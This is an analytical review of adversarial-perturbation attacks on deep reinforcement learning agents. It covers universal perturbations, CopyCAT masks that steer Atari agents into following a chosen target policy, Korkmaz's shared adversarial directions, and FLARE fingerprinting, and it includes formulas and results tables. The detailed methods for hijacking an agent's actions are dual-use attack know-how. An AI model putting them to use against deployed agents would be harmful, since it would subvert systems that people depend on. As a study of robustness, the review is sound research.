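Without the bound, the closest shared pattern is the average of the four separate ones. Tekgul and Marchal therefore average each DeepFool push over the frames. If w_k is the part of the boundary normal that belongs to frame k, and N is the number of frames, every frame receives

Δr̃ = lead / (N · ‖w‖₂²) · (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N)

This averaged push usually stops short of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the fraction of the lead that it removes is

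‖w_1 + … + w_N‖₂² / (N · ‖w‖₂²)

which equals 1 only when the normal is the same in every frame. In their proof, Tekgul and Marchal leave the scaling factor unchanged on the grounds that this keeps the size of the update the same, but the averaging itself makes the update smaller. DeepFool can make up for this by repeating the step, which may be one reason why UAP-O takes longer to compute than UAP-S. When the four parts of the normal cancel out completely, no small shared pattern can cross that boundary.

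The two-number example shows how much sharing one change across frames limits UAP-O, if x and y are the same pixel in two successive frames. For the state with a difference of 0.1, UAP-S changes (x, y) by (−0.04, 0.02) and reaches the boundary. UAP-O averages these two changes and applies the result, −0.01, to both frames, which lowers the difference only to 0.09. Repeating the step moves the shared change toward −0.10, the largest allowed, which would only just reach the boundary. Under the same limit, UAP-S can lower a difference by up to 0.3, but UAP-O by at most 0.1.

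To detect motion, a network would need to give the same pixel opposite weights in successive frames. UAP-O adds the same pattern to every frame, which leaves the differences between frames unchanged, so it can't create false motion that way and has to change how the scene looks to the network. UAP-S can do both because its patterns differ from frame to frame. This may help explain why UAP-S cut the return by more than half in every Atari experiment at a bound of 0.004, while Tekgul and Marchal describe UAP-O as effective at 0.006 and above.

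UAP-O has a practical advantage because the attacker never has to rewrite stored frames, which UAP-S requires when the victim uses the usual sliding stack. Tekgul and Marchal describe an agent that forms a new state from the last four observations at every fourth observation. Taken literally, this means no frame appears in two states, so each frame keeps one position and the attacker can add the four UAP-S patterns in rotation without rewriting stored frames. If a state contains only one observation, the two attacks are identical.

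### Attacking a robot's value estimate

A simulated robot's policy outputs a list of real numbers, such as the forces at its joints. There is no finite set of actions to rank and no boundary between one action and the next, so the search can't check whether the choice has changed. Tekgul and Marchal attack the critic instead. For each recorded state, they look for a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate by more than a chosen margin α:

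V(s + r) + α < V(s)

DeepFool's step carries over, with this threshold in place of the decision boundary. If s* is the recorded state with the current pattern added, a straight-line approximation gives

Δr = −(V(s*) − V(s) + α) / ‖∇V(s*)‖₂² · ∇V(s*)

The attacker clips the sum as before and repeats the search until the perturbation succeeds in 95% of the recorded states. Success now presumably means that the estimate falls far enough, since the policy has no discrete action to change.

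The pseudocode for this version repeats the faulty clipping line and also contains a misprint. It computes an extra push only if V(s + r) + α < V(s), which means the pattern has already succeeded. As written, r would never change, because the search starts from r = 0 and V(s) + α can't be smaller than V(s) when α is positive. The test has to be V(s + r) + α ≥ V(s) to match the discrete version, which corrects only the states where the pattern has failed. The pseudocode also uses a filtered recording, but the filter's formula needs a finite set of actions, and Tekgul and Marchal do not explain how they adapted it.

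A lower estimate from the critic doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action, because the actor controls the robot. Suppose the critic's estimate is x + 2y, the actor sets a joint force of 2x − y, and α is 0.2. The shortest push that lowers the estimate by 0.2 is (−0.04, −0.08). It changes the force by −0.08 + 0.08 = 0, so the robot moves as it would have without the attack. With a bound of 0.1, one of the two patterns that change the force most is (−0.10, 0.10). It lowers the force by 0.3 but raises the critic's estimate by 0.1, so an attacker who wanted a lower estimate would reject it.

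Real actors and critics are rarely this independent, because they often share their lower layers, and a perturbation that disturbs those layers is likely to affect both. But even when the action changes, the critic's estimate doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The critic computes V(s + r) from the perturbed input, while the robot is still in state s. If the perturbed input looks like the start of a fall, the actor may respond with a cautious step that does little damage.

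Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge the problem. They tested the attack on PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid, two simulated walking robots, and concluded that attacks relying only on the value function need a bound of at least 0.2 to fool policies effectively. The inputs are readings such as joint positions and velocities, so that bound isn't directly comparable with 0.01 for a pixel. FGSM, OSFW and OSFW(U) also targeted the critic in these experiments, so their results have the same weakness.

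To fix this, they propose copying the actor as well and searching for a pattern that maximises the total variation distance between its action distributions with and without the perturbation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It would directly measure the attack's effect on the robot's behaviour, but still wouldn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They left the modified attack for future work.

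## One precomputed mask for each action: steering an agent

The attacks designed by Tekgul and colleagues make an agent act wrongly, but the attacker can't choose what the agent does instead. Hussenot and colleagues built CopyCAT to give the attacker that control. The attacker computes a mask for each action in the game in advance and, by choosing which one to add at each step, can make the victim play as some other policy would.

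That other policy is the target policy. The attacker can train it or write it by hand, and it can have any aim, including the lowest possible score. During play, each decision has three steps:

1. The target policy reads the true observations and names an action.
2. The attacker adds the stored mask for that action to the newest frame.
3. The victim stacks this frame with the three before it and picks an action. If the mask works, this is the action the target policy named.

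Each mask is the same in every state, and the target policy's action in the current state determines which mask is applied. The target policy therefore determines how the agent plays, and the victim's network only turns masks into joystick moves.

An attack that came before CopyCAT also gave agents a new goal. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) made Pong agents aim for the middle fifth of the opponent's end line instead of trying to win. They trained a second network to perturb the victim's input, using the new goal as its reward. The victims then did about as well at the goal as agents trained for it from scratch. But that network computes a new perturbation for every state and must be retrained for each new goal. CopyCAT's masks don't depend on the goal, so an attacker can reuse them with another target policy.

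### The objective and its misprinted sign

The attacker first records 10,000 observations while the victim plays undisturbed. For each action a, the attacker then looks for the mask δ_a that maximises

average over the recording of log π(a | f(o_t + δ_a, o_1, …, o_{t−1})) − α·‖δ_a‖₂, with ‖δ_a‖∞ < ε

As before, f builds the victim's state from the observations. The first term is the average log-probability of action a when the mask is applied to the newest frame. The second term penalises the mask's overall size, and α sets the strength of that penalty.

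In *CopyCAT*, however, the second term has a plus sign, so the formula as written would reward large masks. The sign is almost certainly a mistake, and an earlier draft shows how it could have happened. That draft, *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019), minimises −log π(a|…) + α·‖δ_a‖₂² (written with a KL divergence, which is equivalent here), so the plus sign penalises large masks. Turning the problem into a maximisation should have reversed both signs, but only the first one changed.

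The results are also consistent with a penalty on the mask's size. Hussenot and colleagues call α a regularisation parameter and report that the masks succeed more often as α gets smaller, as expected when a penalty weakens. A reward for size would have pushed even pixels that hardly affect the victim to the bound, but the published masks are much smaller than that.

To solve the problem, the attacker takes gradient steps on batches of eight observations and, after each step, brings any pixel that has gone past the bound back within it. One pass through the recording gives 1,250 updates. For a victim with two actions, a and b, and a softmax over its Q-values, the gradient for one observation is

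∇ log π(a|s) = (1 − π(a|s)) · (∇Q(s,a) − ∇Q(s,b))

If action a already has a probability of 0.99 under the mask, the first factor is 0.01 and the observation barely affects the update. If the probability is 0.05, the factor is 0.95. The updates therefore depend mostly on states where the mask is failing. The iterative search behind UAP-S does something similar, but it skips a state once the action has changed, while CopyCAT keeps increasing the probability of the mask's action. This gives the mask some margin in states that the recording doesn't contain.

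### Clean frames in training, masked frames in play

The attacker optimises a mask on recorded states whose three older frames are clean. During play, each of those frames already has the mask that was added when it arrived. In a game with six actions, the older frames can have 216 different combinations of masks, none of which appeared during optimisation.

A mask could work once and then fail when the target policy chooses the same action again. Suppose the victim takes action a only if a certain pixel has brightened by more than 0.03 since the previous frame. A mask that brightens the pixel by 0.04 works if the previous frame is clean. If the target policy chooses a again at the next decision, both frames carry the same mask, so the pixel has not brightened and the mask fails. The objective does not discourage such a mask.

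In the draft, Hussenot and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding random noise of up to 50 grey levels to the older frames when optimising each mask, as a stand-in for whatever masks those frames might carry. They also recorded 25 episodes played by the target policy along with 25 played by the victim, because a victim under control should start to see what the target policy normally sees. In the final version, they dropped both precautions and used only the victim's recordings.

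In the final version's experiments, over 99% of the victim's actions matched the target policy's, even though the older frames also carried masks throughout. The masks evidently didn't rely much on differences between consecutive frames. Hussenot and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a mask moves all observations together into a region where the policy always picks the same action. This would explain why the mask also works on unfamiliar observations.

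### Making a weaker player copy a stronger one

In the main experiments, the victims were DQN agents and the target policy was that of an agent trained with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN. Hussenot and colleagues chose three games in which Rainbow clearly scores higher than DQN: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. They attacked five victims, each trained from a different random start, and played 80 games with each, so every average covers 400 games. All the games had "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which stops an agent from succeeding by replaying a memorised sequence of moves.

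Raising the victim's score is a good test of whether an attack controls the agent. Almost any disturbance can lower a score, so a low score under attack is weak evidence of control. If a DQN agent scores as much as Rainbow, which it can't do by itself, the extra points must come from following Rainbow's choices. Hussenot and colleagues stress that they used the return only as a proxy for behaviour and were not trying to improve DQN.

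The return is an imperfect stand-in, since two agents can earn the same score in different ways. It is more convincing alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of decisions in which the victim takes the action that the target policy named. With a bound of at least 0.04 (about 10 of 255 grey levels) and a size penalty α below 10⁻⁶, CopyCAT's masks consistently made the victims take the target action in over 99% of decisions, and the victims' average return reached Rainbow's.

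The comparison of returns is limited because Hussenot and colleagues used only one Rainbow agent per game, and its scores varied a lot from game to game. They also left the spread of the returns out of their graphs, reasoning that a perfect copy would vary just as much. The averages can therefore show that the victims reached Rainbow's level, but not that the scores were distributed the same way.

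### Why 85% of the actions is not enough

With a smaller bound, the masks still produced the target action about 85% of the time, but the return never reached Rainbow's. (*CopyCAT* gives this bound as 5, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, which would be about 0.02.) An 85% success rate would badly compromise an image classifier, but an agent makes one decision after another, so the masks' failures add up.

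At 15 decisions a second, a success rate of 85% means more than two wrong actions every second, while 99% means about one every seven seconds. A manoeuvre such as lining up a shot and then dodging takes at least two thirds of a second, or ten decisions. If failures were independent, the chance of ten correct decisions in a row would be 20% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one.

The failures probably aren't independent. The victim's action is often hardest to change in the states where the choice matters most, such as when a laser is about to hit the player's ship. An attack could then fail in a small share of states and still lose much of its influence on the score. Hussenot and colleagues do not report where the failures occurred, so this is a guess.

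The success rate also includes states where DQN and Rainbow would have chosen the same action without an attack, which happens often because they learned the same games. Suppose they agree in 40% of states and the masks never disrupt this agreement. An overall success rate of 85% then means the masks succeeded in only 75% of the remaining states. For this reason, Hussenot and colleagues plot the agreement rate without an attack next to the success rates.

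Tretschk and colleagues had found a similar gap in Pong. For comparison with their trained network, they also tried the direct method, in which a target policy selects an action at every step and FGSM computes a perturbation to induce it. They tested this method on two groups of victims whose training differed in length and schedule. The table compares their results with those from the two versions of the CopyCAT work.

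| Attack | Victims | Target action taken | Target's level of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at every step | Pong agents with longer training | 49–61% | Fell well short |
| FGSM at every step | Pong agents with shorter training | 86–95% | About matched |
| FGSM at every step, newest frame only | DQN, Space Invaders | At most about 75% | Never reached |
| Action masks, smaller bound | DQN, Atari | About 85% | Never reached |
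| Iterative attack at every step (draft) | DQN, Space Invaders and HERO | Over 95% in the best games | Nearly reached |
| Action masks, bound of 0.04 or more | DQN, three Atari games | Over 99% | Reached |

The success rate needed to control an agent differs between games. In Pong, 86–95% was enough to send the ball to the middle of the opponent's line, while in the other games about 85% was too low to match Rainbow. The required rate presumably depends on how forgiving the task is. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way for one decision can often recover before the ball arrives, but a ship that moves into a laser loses a life. Even a high success rate per action therefore doesn't by itself show that an attacker can steer the agent.

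### Why stored masks beat a fresh gradient step

Hussenot and colleagues compared the masks with a targeted version of FGSM that computes a new perturbation at every step. To give both attacks the same access, they let FGSM change only the newest frame. The same Rainbow agent chose the target actions for both attacks. FGSM's success rate peaked at about 75% in Space Invaders, and the agent it steered didn't reach Rainbow's return in any of the three games.

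The best per-step attack is at least as strong as the best precomputed set of masks, but FGSM is far from the best per-step attack. It uses a single gradient step with no check on the result, while CopyCAT optimises each mask over many steps, with corrections wherever the mask fails. The experiment therefore compares carefully optimised fixed masks with rough perturbations tailored to each step. Hussenot and colleagues left out fully optimised per-step attacks because they would be too slow to use during a game.

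A single step is also poorly suited to forcing a particular action. Forcing action b means making the agent rank b above every alternative, which is harder than getting any one alternative ranked above the agent's preferred action. The gradient gives the right direction for a tiny change, but FGSM moves every pixel by the full bound, and the network's response can be nonlinear over that distance. A larger step may then be less accurate than a smaller one. When Tretschk and colleagues searched for the FGSM perturbation size that forced the target action most often, the best value was a tenth of the size they normally allowed their trained network.

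In the draft, Hussenot and colleagues also tried attacks that use several gradient steps to compute a new perturbation in each state, a comparison missing from the final version. In Space Invaders, these attacks brought DQN almost up to Rainbow's average with a limit of about 1.5 grey levels, while one-step FGSM fell short. The masks needed 10 grey levels, but the figures aren't directly comparable because some of the attacks limited the largest change and others the average over all pixels. Even so, the result shows that FGSM fell short because it took only one step, not because it computed a new perturbation each time. If an attacker had time for several steps per decision, the masks would lose their advantage.

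### How large the masks are

The masks also use less of the allowed change than FGSM. Hussenot and colleagues show a Space Invaders mask, computed with a bound of 0.03, that is meant to make the agent do nothing. Its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is 0.78. FGSM changes all 7,056 pixels of the frame by the full 0.03, so its L2 norm at the same bound is √7,056 × 0.03 = 2.52.

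The mask's squared length is less than a tenth of what it would be if every pixel changed by the full bound. Changing 676 pixels by the full bound and leaving the other 6,380 alone would give the same length of 0.78. The size penalty helps here by removing changes to pixels that do little to make the victim choose the action.

In the draft, concentrating the change also made an untargeted attack more effective. Hussenot and colleagues averaged the gradients over a recorded episode, much as OSFW(U) does, and added the resulting pattern to every frame a Rainbow agent received in Space Invaders. When they limited the pattern's Euclidean length to the equivalent of one grey level per pixel, the agent scored no better than a random player. Patterns that changed every pixel by the same amount were ineffective.

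Steering took larger changes than this. The draft's targeted masks had a size penalty but no limit per pixel, and one example for Space Invaders changed some pixels by as much as 75 grey levels. Hussenot and colleagues concede that the masks were visible but argue that a person could play just as well with them on the screen. The final version's example has a little over half the Euclidean length of the draft's and changes no pixel by more than about 8 grey levels, though changes of that size still survive rounding to 8-bit values.

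### A victim that knows nothing about the game

A trained DQN agent already plays fairly well, so it could reach Rainbow's score even if the attacker controlled only some of its decisions. To rule this out, Hussenot and colleagues attacked an untrained DQN network with random weights. The masks made it follow Rainbow in all three games. Since this network has no skill of its own, any points beyond what a random network would score come from the target policy.

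This is also a harder test of the masks. If Hussenot and colleagues recorded the untrained victim in the same way as the others, the recording contained only very poor play. The agent should get much further when Rainbow directs it. In HERO, a platform game with changing surroundings, it would then see scenes that the recording didn't contain.

FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT against the untrained victims. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that an untrained network is easier to fool than a trained one, but the draft suggests the opposite on one measure. There, per-step attacks in Space Invaders needed a limit of about 5 grey levels to bring an untrained agent to Rainbow's score, while about 1.5 brought a trained agent close to it. The draft that reports these results also describes the task as harder with an untrained agent.

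Both results can be true. A random network may respond to a perturbation more simply, so that one gradient step is accurate enough to choose the action. But the network rarely picks a sensible action by chance, so the attacker has to impose nearly every move, including those a trained agent would have made without the attack. The experiment shows that CopyCAT's advantage over FGSM depends on the victim, but not that training makes a policy harder to steer.

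### Steering without the victim's weights

Hussenot and colleagues also tried a version for an attacker who can't read the victim's weights but can query it, and who has other agents trained with the same algorithm. They used four such proxy agents and optimised each mask against a weighted average of the agents' action probabilities. They drew new random averaging weights throughout the optimisation, so that a mask had to work on every mixture of the four, not just an equal one. They hoped that the victim would behave like one of these mixtures.

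They computed 100 masks for each action from different random starts and tested them on the victim. In each trial, they took four consecutive recorded frames, put randomly chosen masks on the first three and the candidate mask on the last, and checked whether the victim picked the intended action. For each action, they kept the mask that succeeded most often. This selection also compensates for the clean frames in training, because a mask that works only after clean frames would do badly in the trials.

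On Air Raid, the selected masks steered the victim, though less well than masks computed from its own weights. Hussenot and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it covers one game. The attacker must also query the victim many times to test each candidate mask, and six actions give 600 candidates. An attacker who could only watch the agent play couldn't make this selection, and the experiment doesn't show how well unselected masks would work.

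Agents trained with the same algorithm can have very different decision boundaries, which makes transfer harder. Hussenot and colleagues therefore suggest training the proxies to imitate the victim, but did not try this.

### The same method on photographs

Atari frames are simple, and frames from the same game look alike. To check that the method doesn't depend on this, Hussenot and colleagues computed a mask meant to make the image classifier VGG-16 label any photograph as a tiger shark. They drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set, used 80 to compute the mask and tested it on the rest. After 200 passes over the training photographs (2,000 updates), the classifier labeled 90% of them and 88.44% of the test photographs as tiger sharks.

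The mask worked almost as well on hundreds of new pictures as on the 80 unrelated ones it was fitted to, so it had not just exploited peculiarities of the 80. OSFW(U) fooled the same type of network on at most 30% of images, although it only had to change the label, not force a particular one. This contrast again suggests that repeated correction makes a large difference. We can't tell how large, because Hussenot and colleagues don't state the bound they used for this test, and a larger bound makes any attack easier. They also tried only one label and one network.

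### Choosing what the agent should do

No one appears to have published a replication of the Atari experiments. In their survey, Schott and colleagues describe universal perturbations as less effective than those crafted for each observation, but as requiring very little computation to apply. The difference in effectiveness holds when the attacks are equally well optimised, but CopyCAT's results against FGSM show that it doesn't hold for every pair of attacks.

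Later work pays more attention to the target policy, which CopyCAT takes as given. An attacker who wants to do harm has to know which behaviour is harmful, and Rainbow's good play doesn't reveal that. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a two-stage attack. The attacker first trains a deceptive policy that explores the environment to find the worst behaviour, then perturbs the victim's observations to make the victim imitate this policy. An attacker could use such a policy to choose among CopyCAT's masks, but the masks might then have to work in situations that a competent victim never reaches and that are therefore missing from the recorded observations.

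In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), human operators take the place of the target policy. They use a small set of stored patches, one for each direction of movement, to steer robots that learned by imitation. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single fixed pattern, which pushes a robot's movement towards one value the attacker chose in advance.

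## Why one direction works in many different states

Hussenot and colleagues' action masks succeeded in over 99% of decisions, even though the screen kept changing. A linear policy is the simplest policy in which a single pattern can work across many states, and it also shows which actions a constant pattern can't change.

### The same shift in every state

A linear policy has a list of weights for each action. It multiplies the input values by these weights, adds up the results to get a score, and takes the action with the highest score. If w_a is the list of weights for action a, adding a pattern r to state s changes the score to

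w_a·(s + r) = w_a·s + w_a·r

The last term does not contain s, so the pattern shifts a given action's score by the same amount in every state. Suppose it raises the score of action b more than that of any other action. The policy then switches to b in every state where b's gain over the other actions is larger than its original deficit. If the pattern is large enough, the policy takes b in every state.

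In states where the policy already takes b, the pattern widens b's lead and the action stays the same. If the policy takes b in a share p of states without an attack, the fooling rate therefore can't exceed 1 − p. The attacker gets the highest fooling rate by favouring an action that the policy seldom takes. UAP-S and UAP-O aim for a fooling rate of 95%, which is possible against a linear policy only if it takes b in at most 5% of the recorded states.

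This ceiling on the fooling rate does not limit the damage. Suppose an agent moves its paddle up in 40% of states normally and in all states under attack. The fooling rate is only 60%, even though the attack determines the paddle's movement in every state.

In a deep network, the gradient changes from state to state. The same pattern can favour "up" in one state and "down" in another, so the ceiling need not hold. Image classifiers still behave somewhat like the linear case. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation moved most images to a few "dominant labels", even though their search doesn't target any particular label. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a related finding that a network's outputs for a perturbed image correlate strongly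 with those for the perturbation alone and only weakly with those for the clean image.

### Why random noise of the same size does little

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, extended the linear argument from actions to the return. In a high-sensitivity direction, a perturbation greatly lowers the expected return, while a random perturbation of the same length hardly affects it. Korkmaz proved that the weights w_b of a harmful action b form such a direction under these conditions:

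- The weights of different actions don't point in nearly the same direction, and no action's weights are much larger than another's.
- A large part of the return comes from a set of states in which the best action earns a reward of 1, and b earns nothing in many of them.
- In these states, the best action's score leads every other score by at least c and at most d, where c and d are positive constants.

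The proof adds ε·w_b to the state, with

ε = 2d / ((1 − α)·‖w_b‖²)

Here α is a number below 1 that limits how much the weights of different actions overlap. The perturbation raises b's score by ε·‖w_b‖² and any other score by less than α times that amount. The score of b therefore rises by more than 2d relative to every other score. This is over twice the largest gap it has to close, so the policy takes b in all of these states.

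A random perturbation has little effect because, with many inputs, it is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. With 28,224 inputs, its component along w_b is typically about 1/√28,224, or 1/168, of its length. It would therefore have to be about 168 times as long as a perturbation along w_b to shift b's score by the same amount. The minimum lead c keeps the small shifts from random noise from changing the action.

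The proof counts rewards in a fixed set of states, but an agent that keeps taking action b will soon reach other states, where its rewards could be higher or lower. The proof also assumes that each action has one set of weights for all states. Experiments are needed to test whether deep policies are similar enough to this.

### A direction from one state, applied to a whole episode

Korkmaz trained agents on six Atari games with Double DQN, a variant of DQN. The attack takes one random state from one episode and computes a small perturbation that changes the agent's action there. It scales this perturbation to a fixed length and adds it to every state of another episode. Korkmaz chose the length so that Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm, and measured the damage as

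impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − worst score)

The worst score is what the agent gets by taking the worst possible action in every state. An attack's impact is 0 if it does no harm and 1 if it does as much harm as always taking the worst action.

Korkmaz computed the directions with two methods. The Carlini-Wagner method searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the action. The elastic-net method also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. The table compares a direction computed in one state with new directions computed in every state, with results averaged over ten episodes.

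| Game | Elastic-net, new in every state | Elastic-net, from one state | Carlini-Wagner, new in every state | Carlini-Wagner, from one state | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.876 | 0.649 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.646 | 0.956 | 0.054 |
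| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.334 | 0.228 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, the direction from one state matched or beat new directions in every game except TimePilot. With the Carlini-Wagner method, it did worse in four games, though the differences in JamesBond and TimePilot are within the margin of error. In BankHeist and JamesBond, it did little or no more damage than noise. A perturbation that changes the action in one state therefore doesn't always work in others, and whether it does depends heavily on the method used to compute it.

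Korkmaz does not say how many source states the averages cover. If there were only a few, another draw could give quite different numbers.

### How a fixed direction can do more damage than new ones

The per-step attack only looked for a nearby change of action, whether or not the new action was harmful, so it was not the best possible attack. In JamesBond, this attack made the agent take different wrong actions in different states. The fixed elastic-net direction kept pushing the agent towards action 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear deadly obstacles. In CrazyClimber, a steady push towards one action left the agent stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from.

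Korkmaz also measured what share of all changed actions went to the most favoured action, or pair of actions:

| Game | Favoured action | Share of changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 1 | 70.8% |
| BankHeist | 16 | 38.0% |
| JamesBond | 12 | 34.5% |
| RoadRunner | 4 and 12, which both move left | 27.9% |
| TimePilot | 1 | 18.5% |

RoadRunner has 18 actions, so if the changes were spread evenly, any two actions would receive about 12% of them. The perturbation clearly shifted the policy towards moving left, but most of the changes were still to other actions. A strong enough perturbation would make a linear policy switch to the same action every time.

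In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, the main change was from one particular action to another. The share for CrazyClimber is hard to interpret, because an agent stuck in one position makes the same switch repeatedly. JamesBond is closer to the linear case, since many different actions changed to action 12.

Korkmaz also recorded what the agent would have done at each step of an attacked episode if its input had been clean. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the mix of these actions was much the same as in a normal episode. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, it was very different, so the attack had led the agent into unusual situations. The direction still worked in those situations, although it came from a normal episode.

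### Why the same directions keep coming up

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much the sensitive directions in different frames have in common. They attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal state that it updates with every frame. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 600 frames to lower the critic's estimate. The inputs had 12,288 values, but 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the perturbations' spectral energy (roughly, their total squared length).

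These directions depend on the victim. When Wang and colleagues limited the attack to their 32 directions, the return in a simulated walking task fell by 26.1%. With 32 random directions and the same optimisation, it fell by only 6.9%.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the overlap. The first is the encoder, the part of the network that compresses each frame into far fewer numbers. Any gradient has to pass through these numbers, which limits the directions it can take in a given frame. The second is that the scene changes slowly, and so does the encoder's response to it. Only the second reason explains why different frames share directions, since the encoder could otherwise respond to different pixels each time.

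Static parts of the screen may also help one perturbation work in many states. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much worse the agent's chosen action became, according to its own Q-values. In RoadRunner, the most sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen that the player can't reach. If such an area looks the same throughout the game, a perturbation there is added to the same pixel values in every frame.

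Directions can also recur from one run to another. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the direction z that best matches the loss gradients gᵢ over a set of states, meaning the one with the highest average (z·gᵢ)². Korkmaz then scored the best direction from one run on the states of another run of the same agent, and divided that score by the highest possible score on those states. The ratio was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong.

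Pong has the lowest value on this measure, yet a single direction did more damage in Pong than in any other game in the 2022 experiments. A direction evidently doesn't have to be the most sensitive one in every run to make the agent lose. The measure also shows only whether the agent's top direction stays much the same, not how much of its total sensitivity lies in that direction.

This measure and the 32-direction result also don't account for the sign of a direction. If a pattern changes the action in half of the states and its reverse changes it in the other half, both analyses would show one strong shared direction, but a constant pattern could work in only half of the states. An attacker who can reverse the pattern when needed avoids this limit. In Pong, the attack by Wang and colleagues, which adjusts its mix of the 32 directions at every frame, lowered the score by 86%, while a constant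 pattern lowered it by 14%.

### Directions from another game

Surprisingly, Korkmaz (2022) found that a direction computed in one game can also harm an agent trained on another. The table gives the impact for each target game but doesn't name the source game.

| Target game | Elastic-net direction from another game | Carlini-Wagner direction from another game |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.496 | 0.022 |
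| RoadRunner | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.312 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.946 | 0.966 |

With both methods, directions from another game did more damage in JamesBond than directions from JamesBond itself. Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features, which are patterns that help an agent choose good actions but that a tiny perturbation can alter. If so, the weakness comes from the games as well as the networks.

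The elastic-net results may have a simpler explanation: a few strong dots might confuse an agent however they were computed, especially in Pong, where they can look like a ball. Gaussian noise spreads its length over all 28,224 input values, so it changes each by about 1/168 of the total length. A perturbation of the same length that changes only 100 values changes each by a tenth of the total, or about 17 times as much. Korkmaz could have tested this explanation by shuffling the pixels of an elastic-net perturbation, which would keep the dots but destroy the direction, but the paper reports no such test.

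The Carlini-Wagner directions, which have no penalty to make them sparse, did no more damage than noise in three of the six games when they came from another game. This fits the simpler explanation, but they worked very well in RoadRunner and Pong, so sparse dots may not explain everything.

The agents also have similar networks and receive their input in the same format, which could give them similar weaknesses even if the games have little in common. Results for image classifiers suggest that network design matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks trained on the same photographs. Patterns transferred between VGG-16 and VGG-19, or between VGG-F and CaffeNet, had fooling rates of 72–74%, while no other pair exceeded 64%.

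Korkmaz tried four versions of the Double DQN network in Pong, and directions from one version had an impact of 1.0 on all of them. But almost every direction works in Pong, so we can't tell from this result whether the network's design matters.

The steady push towards one action is also inconclusive evidence that the direction corresponds to a feature the agent uses. A linear policy would be pushed just as steadily by any direction that raises one action's score, even if no pattern in the game resembled it. Korkmaz does treat the push as evidence of such a feature, but points out that the feature need not favour the same action everywhere. To show that a feature is useful, an experiment would have to test whether it helps an agent choose actions in clean frames.

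### Agents trained to resist perturbations

Korkmaz also applied directions from ordinary agents to agents trained to choose the same action when the input changes slightly. When the direction came from the same game, its impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. Directions from another game had impacts of 0.659, 0.241 and 0.546, respectively, while the impact of noise never exceeded 0.061. Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of agent share exactly the same high-sensitivity directions.

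The experiment shows only that some of the ordinary agents' directions still harm the more robust agents, which may be more sensitive to other directions. In the 2021 pixel tests, Korkmaz found that this kind of training removed some sensitivities and created others, although a similar pattern remained around the fuel gauge in BankHeist. In 2024, Korkmaz found that the main sensitive directions had moved to different parts of the screen and described them as disjoint from those of ordinary agents.

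These results are compatible if a direction can be harmful without being the most sensitive one. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) adds that robust training may also reduce the overlap between the perturbation directions for different inputs. The perturbations for different images lay mostly in a small set of shared directions in ordinary image classifiers, but not in adversarially trained ones.

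### Patterns that identify one policy

In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) looked for universal perturbations that work on one policy and its modified copies, but not on policies that someone else trained for the same game. The policy's owner can use these perturbations as fingerprints to check whether a suspicious agent is a stolen copy.

The owner first trains five other policies with the same algorithm and network design. FLARE then looks for a perturbation r, with a bound of 0.05, that maximises

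L(π₀(s + r), a₀) − average over i of L(πᵢ(s + r), aᵢ), counting policy i only if aᵢ = a₀

Here π₀ is the owner's policy, πᵢ is one of the other five, and a₀ and aᵢ are the actions they take in the clean state. L is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as a policy becomes less likely to take the given action. The first term favors perturbations that move the owner's policy away from its usual action, and the second favors those that don't change the other policies' actions. FLARE averages the gradient over 100 random states from a recorded episode, much as OSFW(U) does with the first k states.

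A candidate must have a fooling rate of at least 80% on the owner's policy and pass this test:

fooling rate × max over i of (1 − AAᵢ) ≥ 0.7

The action agreement AAᵢ is the share of states in which policy i and the owner's policy take the same action when both receive the perturbation. Because the formula uses the maximum, a candidate could pass even if four of the five policies always took the same action as the owner's policy. Using the minimum would require all five to react differently.

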